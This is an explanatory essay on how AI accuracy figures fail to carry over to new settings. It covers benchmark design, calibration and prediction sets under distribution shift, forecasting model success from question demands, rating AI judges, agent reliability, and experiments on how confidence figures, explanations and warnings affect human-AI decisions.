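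*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The percentages are the sizes of the reversed subsets for the sketches and the X-rays. But a correlation of −0.3 means that better models tend to do somewhat worse, not that the best model becomes the worst, and it doesn't measure how many extra errors a patient would face. Salaudeen and colleagues are more careful in the published abstract, where they write that accuracy on the line "can be" a product of averaging over mixed cases. An earlier version had "is often".

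It is also unclear how far the finding applies to today's general-purpose models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that label images without training on the task, and found correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the chosen subsets, with no reversals. They warn against treating this as proof of robustness. The models may already have seen these public datasets, and since nobody trained them specifically on the old setting, both settings may be equally new to them.

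### Whether the usual benchmarks test the right thing

If spurious correlations are common, one might expect accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that score higher on the original data also score higher on new data, to fail more often than it does. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault, because many that are meant to reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations use new data in which those correlations still hold.

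Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes how a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell the animals apart by the background. Suppose one model uses only the background and another uses only the animal's shape.

| | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Old photographs, 95% with the usual background | 95% | 85% |
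| New photographs, 90% with the usual background | 90% | 85% |
| New photographs, 20% with the usual background | 20% | 85% |

The background model is still ahead on the first set of new photographs, so a researcher who tested only on that set would conclude that accuracy carries over. The problem appears only on the second set. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues more generally that a benchmark can expose this problem only if the misleading link reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not have a strong positive correlation between old and new accuracy. Most popular benchmarks have that correlation, so by this argument they cannot show whether a model avoids misleading cues.

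The argument is convincing about what these benchmarks can test, but it leaves open what users should expect. If backgrounds in most real settings resemble those in the first set of new photographs, the ordinary benchmarks fairly represent typical use, and a model that relies on backgrounds is the better choice for most people. Researchers who kept only the benchmarks without accuracy on the line would also be selecting for cases where scores fail to carry over. A user worried about an unusual setting needs those benchmarks, but their results would be too pessimistic for everyone else.

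### Nearly perfect at mathematics, 21% at freelance work

Much more than the source of the images can change between a language model's test and its users' tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Changing any of these can change the score.

QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath in September 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The same model scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the table in Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). The index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects that clients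 had paid for is judged at least as good as the human professional's.

Both scores are correct, and nobody designed the mathematics test to predict freelance work. But someone who hired the model for a design project because it had "97.6% accuracy" would expect about one project in 40 to fail, when four in five could. The 21% would not be a reliable success rate for design projects either, because it is an average over many kinds of project.

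The history of the two tests fits the pattern that Miller and colleagues found. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, according to the paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Newer models beat older ones on both tests, even though the percentages on one test are almost no help in predicting the percentages on the other.

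### Estimating accuracy without right answers

A hospital that installs a model has plenty of new scans but, at first, no confirmed diagnoses to check the model's output against. It can still estimate the model's average accuracy if it assumes that something has stayed the same.

One way to estimate accuracy in a new setting is to assume that accuracy on each type of case has not changed, and reweight the old results to match the new mix of cases. In the type A and type B example, this gave an accuracy of 78% when half the cases were type B. The general method weights each old test case by how common cases like it are in the new data relative to the old data.

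Another is to assume that only the prevalence has changed. A system with sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags a share of cases equal to

0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence).

If it flags 116 of 1,000 new patients, we can calculate, without diagnosing any of them, that the prevalence is (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 2%. That gives a precision of 15.5%, the same as in the low-prevalence table at the start.

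A third method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the new cases. The estimate is right if the confidence scores are still calibrated in the new setting. A variant uses a cut-off instead. If the model's accuracy in the old setting was 92.4%, the developer finds the confidence level that 92.4% of the old cases exceeded, then counts how many new cases exceed it. If 80% do, the estimated accuracy in the new setting is 80%.

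Developers can also compare models with each other. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues reported that when models' accuracy in a new setting follows a straight line against their accuracy in the original one, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer can draw the line from agreement alone and use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting. The method fails if all the models rely on the same misleading cue, because they will then agree while making the same mistakes.

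Each of these methods can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose none of the patients was ill, and the 116 alarms came from a new scanner that had raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11.6%. The hospital would see the same number of alarms, but the precision would be zero. If accuracy on type B had fallen to 40% in the new setting while the model's confidence stayed at 60%, the estimate would still be 78%, but the true figure would be 68%.

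Any method that estimates accuracy from a system's inputs and outputs alone has to make assumptions. Suppose a yes-or-no system is right on 90% of new cases. If every right answer were reversed but the inputs stayed the same, the system's outputs would not change, and neither would the estimate. But the system's accuracy would be 10%, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two situations.

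*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a less artificial example, in a type of general-purpose model for data in tables. Very far from its training data, such a model tends to give every case the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of cases for which that answer is right. On a dataset about forests, the new locations were at elevations where a few species dominate. The model's answer matched them poorly, and accuracy fell. On a dataset about incomes, the new cases were women, fewer of whom had high incomes. Answering "low income" for everyone was right more often than the model's predictions would have been if it had distinguished between them. In both datasets the model had stopped distinguishing between cases, and finding out whether this lowered its accuracy required knowing the correct answers.

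A hospital can estimate a system's accuracy on its own patients fairly well by checking a modest number of cases. If it checks 100 cases chosen at random and the system is right on 90, the margin of error is about 6 points, with no assumption about how the hospital differs from the one in the original test. Checking accuracy on a rare condition takes longer. At MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, 100 hospital stays would include about two patients with sepsis, so the hospital would have to follow more than 5,000 stays to see how the model does on 100 such patients.

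## Whether case-level estimates hold up on unfamiliar cases

A hospital that checks a system's answers on 100 of its own cases learns how accurate the system is there on average, but not which answers to doubt. Confidence scores and prediction sets are meant to identify those answers. They matter most when a case is unlike the test data, because no published accuracy figure applies to it. But developers tune these estimates on familiar cases, so the system may give a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar one.

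### Confidence under growing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early, large study of this problem. They trained neural networks to classify photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion grew, the networks became less accurate, and their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. This happened with every method of estimating confidence that the researchers tried.

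Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. It worked well on ordinary and mildly distorted photographs, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased, because the constant came from familiar cases. Suppose a network is 95% confident on photographs where it is right 85% of the time, and its developers choose a constant that lowers 95% to 85%. If the network is still 95% confident on blurred photographs but right on only 60% of them, the constant still gives 85%, which is 25 points too high. In a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, scaling worsened the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, on data that differed from the training data.

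Ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same task from different random starting settings, did best on most of the tests. An ensemble's confidence comes from averaging the networks' probabilities, so it is less extreme when their predictions differ on a strange input. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or heavy distortion, so the advantage did not come from size alone. But the ensembles' calibration also got worse as the shift grew.

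Most methods also produced very high confidence scores for inputs where every available answer was wrong. For example, networks trained to read handwritten digits often gave one digit a probability near 100% when the image showed a letter.

### Prediction sets that miss whole classes

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its sets contain the right answer, but only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when they are not. They used labelled data from one setting to choose cut-offs that should give 90% coverage, then applied those cut-offs in another setting. The models sorted human actions or objects in pictures into classes.

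| Change of setting | Classes | Average coverage | Coverage of the weakest class | Weakest class, with a cut-off per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by different people | 60 | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| Ordinary to corrupted photographs | 100 | 84% | 39% | 67% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% | 19% | 86% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% | 46% | 62% |
| Actions from a different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

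When a single cut-off set on clip art was applied to photographs, average coverage was well above the 90% target, but for one kind of object the prediction sets left out the right answer about four times in five. Chance does not explain this result, although the weakest of many classes will always look bad partly by chance. Setting a separate cut-off for each class, still using only the clip art, raised coverage for every class to at least 86% on the same photographs.

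That remedy doubled the average size of the sets, from 1.6 answers to 3.3, and did not work everywhere. In the move from sketches to photographs, the weakest class improved, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the sets nearly tripled in size. With the new dataset and sensor, separate cut-offs made almost no difference. Han and colleagues note that a developer could not have predicted from the old cut-offs which of these outcomes would occur.

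### Why more unlabelled cases don't help

A developer in a new setting usually has many inputs but few right answers, and Han and colleagues prove that the inputs alone are not enough. Suppose a hospital wants its prediction sets to include pneumonia for at least 90% of the patients who have it. Pneumonia patients with familiar-looking scans make up 10% of all patients. Another 10% of patients have unfamiliar scans, and the model gives them a low probability of pneumonia.

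Perhaps all the patients with unfamiliar scans have pneumonia, or perhaps none do. The scans look the same either way, so collecting more of them would not show which is true. If all the patients have pneumonia, the prediction sets must include it for at least 80% of them to reach 90% coverage. If none do, pneumonia is a wrong diagnosis in every set that includes it. A method that must reach 90% coverage in both situations will therefore give unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

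The earlier impossibility theorem concerned coverage for every exact combination of features within one population. Here the hospital wants coverage only for a few broad classes, but even unlimited data from the old setting would not provide it. Assumptions can help, as they do with estimates of average accuracy. If only the frequency of each disease has changed, separate cut-offs from the old hospital still work, but the new hospital has to know that nothing else has changed.

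Otherwise it needs labelled cases of its own. Ordinary 90% cut-offs require only nine per class, but Han and colleagues also give a stricter procedure, which provides 95% confidence that the guarantees hold for every class at once. For 60 classes, it needs at least 74 labelled cases per class, or 4,440 in total, before all its cut-offs are usable. With 79 per class, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary cut-offs based on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

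Rare classes increase the number of labels needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, 31,395 labels would have been enough to give every class a usable cut-off if each class had an equal share of them. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, a random sample of that size left an average of 59% of the classes without one.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

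People bring language models new kinds of task all the time, and nobody can label examples of each one in advance. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) therefore try to predict a model's success from the abilities a question requires. Their method, ADeLe, has four steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields, along with features such as how unusual the question is.
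2. The model under study answers the questions. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 of them, from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which its success rate is 50%, and its 18 abilities make up its ability profile.
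4. A separate program uses the ratings and the model's results to estimate its chance of success on a new question.

The levels are based on people, not other AI systems. A level 3 question should require a group of about 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly, and a level 4 question should require about 10,000. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right, so users can't rely on it for questions at that level.

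Few questions require only one ability. One question in the collection, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 5 for knowledge of applied science and 3 for logical reasoning. If a model gets it wrong, the cause could be missing knowledge rather than poor logic. So the researchers leave out questions like this one, where another demand is rated higher, when they fit the curve for logical reasoning.

According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method makes its forecasts by comparing a model's ability profile with the demands of a task. But the main predictor the researchers tested doesn't use the ability profile, which helps to explain a model's strengths and weaknesses. The predictor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which they trained separately for each model on the 18 ratings and on whether the model got each question right.

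### How well the forecasts carried over

Zhou and colleagues studied 15 language models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o1 and several versions of Llama. On familiar tasks, the random forest's estimates were almost perfectly calibrated. To imitate unfamiliar tasks, the researchers kept whole tasks out of its training data and tested it on those. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question: a small Llama model trained for the purpose, and a program that used GloVe, a standard way of representing words as numbers.

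The 2025 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the random forest on new tasks, only slightly lower than on familiar ones. The Llama predictor scored 0.79 and the GloVe predictor 0.74, while giving every question the model's average accuracy would score 0.5. Calibration error was 0.022 for the random forest and 0.075 for the Llama predictor, according to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors. The random forest was therefore only marginally better than the Llama predictor at showing which answers to doubt, as the post's author accepts, but its predicted probabilities were much closer to the actual success rates.

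In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks. The random forest again gave better estimates than the alternatives, but it predicted less well than on familiar material. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that questions covering more combinations of demands would close the gap. Some errors would remain even then, because a model may guess a multiple-choice answer correctly or may have memorised a public question during training. A predictor trained on such successes could overestimate the model's chances on a question that a user has just written.

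Microsoft says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure may be an AUROC, which measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures, rather than an accuracy. GPT-4o's calibration plots show how many of the familiar questions received each predicted chance of success. If those chances are as accurate as the plots suggest, forecasting "right" or "wrong" for each question would be correct about 83% of the time, compared with about 71% for always forecasting "right". The improvement is real but smaller than "88%" might suggest.

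AUROC and calibration error are also overall scores, so the predictor has the same problem as the models it describes. It can score well on average across many withheld tasks even if its estimates on one of them are far too high, so evaluators also need to check each task separately.

### Ranking the verdicts of AI judges

ADeLe learns from thousands of questions with known answers. A 2026 method called SCUR estimates reliability without any. It applies to panels of AI judges, which are language models that developers use to decide, for example, which of two chatbot answers is better. The panel's verdict is usually a majority vote. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), SCUR ranks verdicts by risk using three warning signs:

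- The panel's combined preference is close to 50–50.
- A judge's confidence is low, or it conflicts with what the other judges' responses would predict.
- The judges' preferences change when the researchers swap the order of the two answers or reword the grading instructions.

SCUR turns each sign into a percentile by comparing it with a reference set of other verdicts. If the percentiles are u, c and s, the risk is

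1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

In one example, five judges split three to two, and the majority was wrong. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, and the risk was 0.79. In another, every judge chose the same answer, but people had preferred the other one. SCUR gave this verdict a risk of 0.97 because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, whereas counting votes would have made it look completely safe.

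Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks. Across these benchmarks and five ways of combining the judges' votes, keeping only the safest 80% of verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and keeping only the safest 50% raised it by an average of 12.2 points.

A simpler method achieves much of that gain. Majority verdicts were wrong 26.9% of the time on average, and 14.7% of the time in the half that SCUR ranked safest. Averaging the judges' probabilities and keeping the verdicts furthest from 50–50 gave an error rate of 17.4%, so SCUR's extra signals account for about 2.7 points of the 12.2-point reduction in error. They help more when the judges agree. Among verdicts with the same pattern of votes, SCUR had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best simpler method.

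Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on random items from the same benchmarks that supplied the reference sets, so these results do not show how it would do on unfamiliar material. Its score also only ranks verdicts relative to one another, so a risk of 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of error. In a much harder batch of questions, even the verdicts with the lowest scores could often be wrong. If all the judges share a mistaken belief and keep to it under every change of wording, all three signs may be absent.

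### One success or repeated success

An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps using software tools, can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate three measures that people often confuse. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, and its attempts are independent, then

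- pass@1 = p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

A benchmark usually reports an average over many tasks. Two agents with the same average pass rate can be very different to use.

| | 70% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest |
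|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.8% | 70% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 16.8% | 70% |

The average pass rate of 70% doesn't help users choose between the two agents. Someone who needs one working program and can test it would prefer the agent with an equal chance on every task. A company that wants an agent to process the same kind of refund every day would prefer the one that always succeeds or always fails on a given task, as long as it can do refunds.

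A reader also can't work out the chance of repeated success from the average score. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on one task and a 50% chance on another, for an average of 70%. Its average chance of succeeding five times in a row on the same task is 31%, nearly all of it from the easier task, whereas raising 0.7 to the fifth power gives only 17%. Evaluators have to run each task several times, calculate pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) for each, and then take the average.

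Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of Qwen-3.8-27b, an open-weight language model, on business tasks such as bookings and banking support. The version with extra training by trial and error had a higher average pass rate in all five business areas, including 62% versus 48% in banking support. Yet its observed pass rate was lower on 126 of the 507 tasks. Some of these declines were probably luck, since only 164 of the 417 changes in either direction were statistically significant. But the higher average would have misled a customer who relied on the agent for a task that really did get worse.

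The two versions were almost equally likely to succeed at least once in 20 attempts. The extra training seems mainly to have made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes. The higher average is therefore not evidence that the agent could now handle many new kinds of task.

Repeating tasks also makes it easy to overstate how much a test has measured. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average pass rate is

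(variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × N).

More attempts at each task shrink only the second term of the formula. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work the agent will do. If they are not, further attempts at the same tasks will give a more precise estimate of how the agent performs on a different kind of work.

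## Whether more specific figures lead to better decisions

A more specific accuracy figure is worth having only if people make better decisions with it. Even in the type A and type B example, a user who was right 75% of the time gained only 15 correct answers per 1,000 by overriding the system on all the weak cases and no others. The gain disappears if people are no more accurate than the system on those cases, and shrinks if they can't always recognise them. Researchers need a large experiment to detect a gain this small.

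### Accuracy figures for weak groups

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 online workers 30 cases each from one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. On each task, a third of the participants worked alone, and another third saw the answers of an AI they believed was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers plus a message whenever a case came from a group on which the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

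The AI's answers were mock-ups, which let the researchers fix its accuracy in each group.

| Cases | AI accuracy | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | All kinds | All kinds | All kinds |
| 5 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

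People with the group figures were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews (by 6 to 22 points, with 95% confidence) and on the birds (by 0 to 16 points). They were no more accurate on the satellite images, which people working alone already got right about 90% of the time. To isolate the effect of the group figures, the experiment also included people who saw the AI's answers without those figures. People with the figures were not significantly more accurate overall than these people on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each condition, the margins of error were about 8 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

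The figures clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the group figure avoided that harm. In the other five weak groups, the figures made no significant difference.

The result for the reviews is surprising. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it elsewhere would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants with the group figures averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

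The researchers credit much of the overall improvement to the main group of 20 cases, where people with group figures seemed to rely more on the AI. This makes sense if people who can attribute an AI's errors to particular kinds of case trust it more on the rest. On these 20 cases, people with group figures beat unaided people by about 20 points, compared with about 13 points for people with only the AI's answers. But the paper does not report a significant difference between the two sets of AI users, so this explanation remains tentative.

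The AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%), but participants had read that it was 90% accurate. Both sets of AI users read the same false figure, so the comparison between them is fair. However, weak cases made up a third of the total. If the AI were 90% accurate overall, with 95% accuracy in the main group and an average of 30% in the weak ones, weak cases would make up only about 8%. Any benefit on those cases would then add about a quarter as much to overall accuracy as it would in this study.

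Participants also didn't have to recognise the weak groups, because the message appeared automatically. Someone who has read a model card has to remember the groups and work out whether a case belongs to one.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Training can teach people to recognise the cases an AI system handles poorly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to produce the lessons automatically.

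1. Record how well people do a task alone, and when they choose to rely on the AI.
2. Search for regions, meaning clusters of similar cases, where people would do better by relying on the AI more or less than they do.
3. Ask a language model to describe each region in words, then improve the description using cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Teach each region in a short lesson. The user tries one case and learns the right answer, then sees the description, some more examples, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a recommendation, such as to ignore the AI on highways at night.

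In the main experiment, 50 people in each condition each looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs taken from cars. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI was right 79.0% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers without taking the lessons scored 77.2%, and those who took the lessons scored 82.6%, a significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Even the people without lessons had read a page about the AI that included its accuracy in groups where it did unusually well or badly, so the 5.4-point gain is what the lessons added to those figures.

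It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on selected photographs and learned the right answers, but never saw descriptions of the regions. They scored 80.4%. People given the full lessons scored 2.2 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so practice alone may account for much of the gain.

The lessons did not help on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. People scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to the AI being much better at the task than people working alone, scoring 73% to their 53%, and to its persuasive explanations for its answers.

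They also tried showing the recommendation on screen whenever a case fell into a known region. In the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons spent 7.6 seconds on each photograph with these recommendations and 5.9 seconds without them, and were no more accurate with them. On the exam questions, people who saw recommendations but took no lessons needed six seconds more per question than people without recommendations. They scored 69.8%, which was 5 points lower, although the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

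Training can also give people too low an opinion of an AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They looked at its answer and the words it had highlighted as evidence, corrected the highlights, judged whether the answer was right, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

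The exercise did not improve participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy. Their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. The researchers had chosen debugging cases on which the AI was right only half the time, so that participants would think critically about it. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing that it got about six reviews in ten right, and seeing so many of its errors was unlikely to correct that. A course that concentrates on an AI's failures needs to make clear how rare they are in ordinary use.

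### Figures attached to each prediction

If software shows a figure with every prediction, people don't have to remember which groups it predicts less accurately. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared two such figures: the AI's confidence and its accuracy "for similar individuals". They asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

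The researchers calculated accuracy for similar individuals by training a decision tree to separate the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. The tree sorts people into small groups by features such as age and occupation, and the figure is the AI's accuracy in that person's group. This figure was a rough guide, since the tree correctly classified predictions as right or wrong only 66% of the time after training on equal numbers of each.

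| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's predictions | 79.0% |
| Predictions and the AI's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Predictions and confidence | 82.5% |
| Predictions and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, with about 33 correct predictions instead of 31. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers recruited the people without AI separately instead of assigning them at random. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, the advantage was 3.5 points for confidence and 2.5 for similar individuals, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The first difference is barely significant, and the second could be chance.

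The figures affected people's decisions, for better and for worse. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that four came with low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, also seeing a low accuracy for similar individuals cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by 45%, while seeing a high one raised those odds by 88%. Low confidence scores cut the odds by 39%, and high ones nearly tripled them.

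People can also use such figures sensibly without making more accurate decisions. In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000. Half of them saw how many times out of ten a model was right about similar individuals, a figure based on its calibrated confidence. They followed the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while people without the figure followed it about equally at every confidence level. Yet seeing the figure did not make their final answers more accurate.

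The likely reason is that people and the model did poorly on the same cases. The model was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. A low score correctly identified a doubtful prediction, but people could not make a better one. Some participants could see whether a person was married, information their version of the model lacked. This didn't measurably help them, perhaps because it added so little to accuracy. The model was 83% accurate without it and 84% with it.

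Confidence scores can also do harm. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without seeing confidence scores would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier's scores and 75% with the worst's. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its scores may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display also shaded several possible answers instead of only the top one, so seeing the alternatives may have caused some of the effect.

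Even accurate scores may not produce the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, report initial evidence that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it is. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight, as they did in the large comparison by Berger and colleagues. But an inflated score misleads people about how likely the AI is to be right about their case, even if such scores improve their decisions on average.

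### When a written explanation works better than a number

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. All of them saw answers from ChatGPT-5, an older OpenAI model, to a selection of questions, six of which it got right. Three-quarters also saw one other kind of information.

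| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A student who accepted every one of the AI's answers would have scored 60%. Students who saw the AI's probabilities scored lower than that, and no better than students who saw only its answers. The AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help students spot errors. Unlike a probability, an explanation lets readers look for a flaw in the argument, but students who saw the AI's explanations still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

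Explanations do not always have this advantage. When Cohen and colleagues gave visual puzzles to another 100 students, the AI's help raised accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw explanations, probabilities or only the answer. Students who saw probabilities scored highest, at 60.5%, but the probabilities came from a different model from the one that wrote the explanations. Each condition in both experiments had only 20 students, too few to rule out moderate differences.

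The puzzle experiment suggests that people didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the students who had seen the probabilities. Under this rule, the AI's answer replaces the student's if its probability is far enough above that of the AI's second choice. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They calculated this afterwards from the same 20 students' answers, so the gain could be smaller with new students.

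### Warnings about unusual cases

A simple warning can help people even if it contains no accuracy figure. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an AI's numerical predictions. An AI may do well on inliers, which resemble its training data, and badly on outliers, which do not. People should therefore adjust its predictions more for outliers, but participants adjusted both by similar amounts. Suppose an AI's forecasts are 2 units too low for inliers and 20 units too low for outliers. Someone who adds 11 units to every forecast will end up 9 units too high for inliers and 9 units too low for outliers.

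In the first experiment, people who faced a mixture of inliers and outliers deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more, on average, than people who faced only one kind. In the second, warning people when a case's features made it an outlier cut the deviation by 35%, endorsing inliers cut it by 28%, and doing both cut it by 49%. In the third, the messages still worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

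A program can produce these warnings by comparing a case's features with the training data, so a hospital could use them before it has any confirmed diagnoses of its own. But the program, like other out-of-distribution detectors, may flag an easy case, and the warning could then lead a doctor to change a correct answer.

### Which weaknesses people can act on

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons by Mozannar and colleagues had failed on exam questions. They use two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

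coverage = the AI's wrong answers in the group / all its wrong answers

error ratio = the AI's wrong answers in the group / its right answers in the group.

Type B accounts for 40 of the system's 76 errors in 1,000 cases, so its coverage is 53%. Its error ratio (errors divided by correct answers) is 40/60, or 0.67, compared with 0.04 for type A. Stringham and colleagues treat a type as worth teaching if its ratio is 0.5 or more, meaning the AI is wrong in at least a third of those cases. They add that a lower threshold may suit fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

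Such groups existed in the exam questions. GPT-3.5 passed the threshold in every mathematics subject, so there was something to teach. But the method Mozannar and colleagues had used to write their lessons described the known weaknesses poorly. Stringham and colleagues gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, which worked better in five of seven comparisons. The lessons may have failed partly because they described the wrong things.

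Even good lessons may not raise accuracy. In Stringham and colleagues' user study, teaching helped people anticipate when a language model would fail, but did not make people working with the model more accurate. Someone can correctly decide not to trust a model's algebra and still be unable to do the algebra. Outside an experiment, that person might ask a teacher or leave the question unanswered. Most of these experiments required the person or the AI to answer every question, so they could not measure the benefit of doing either.

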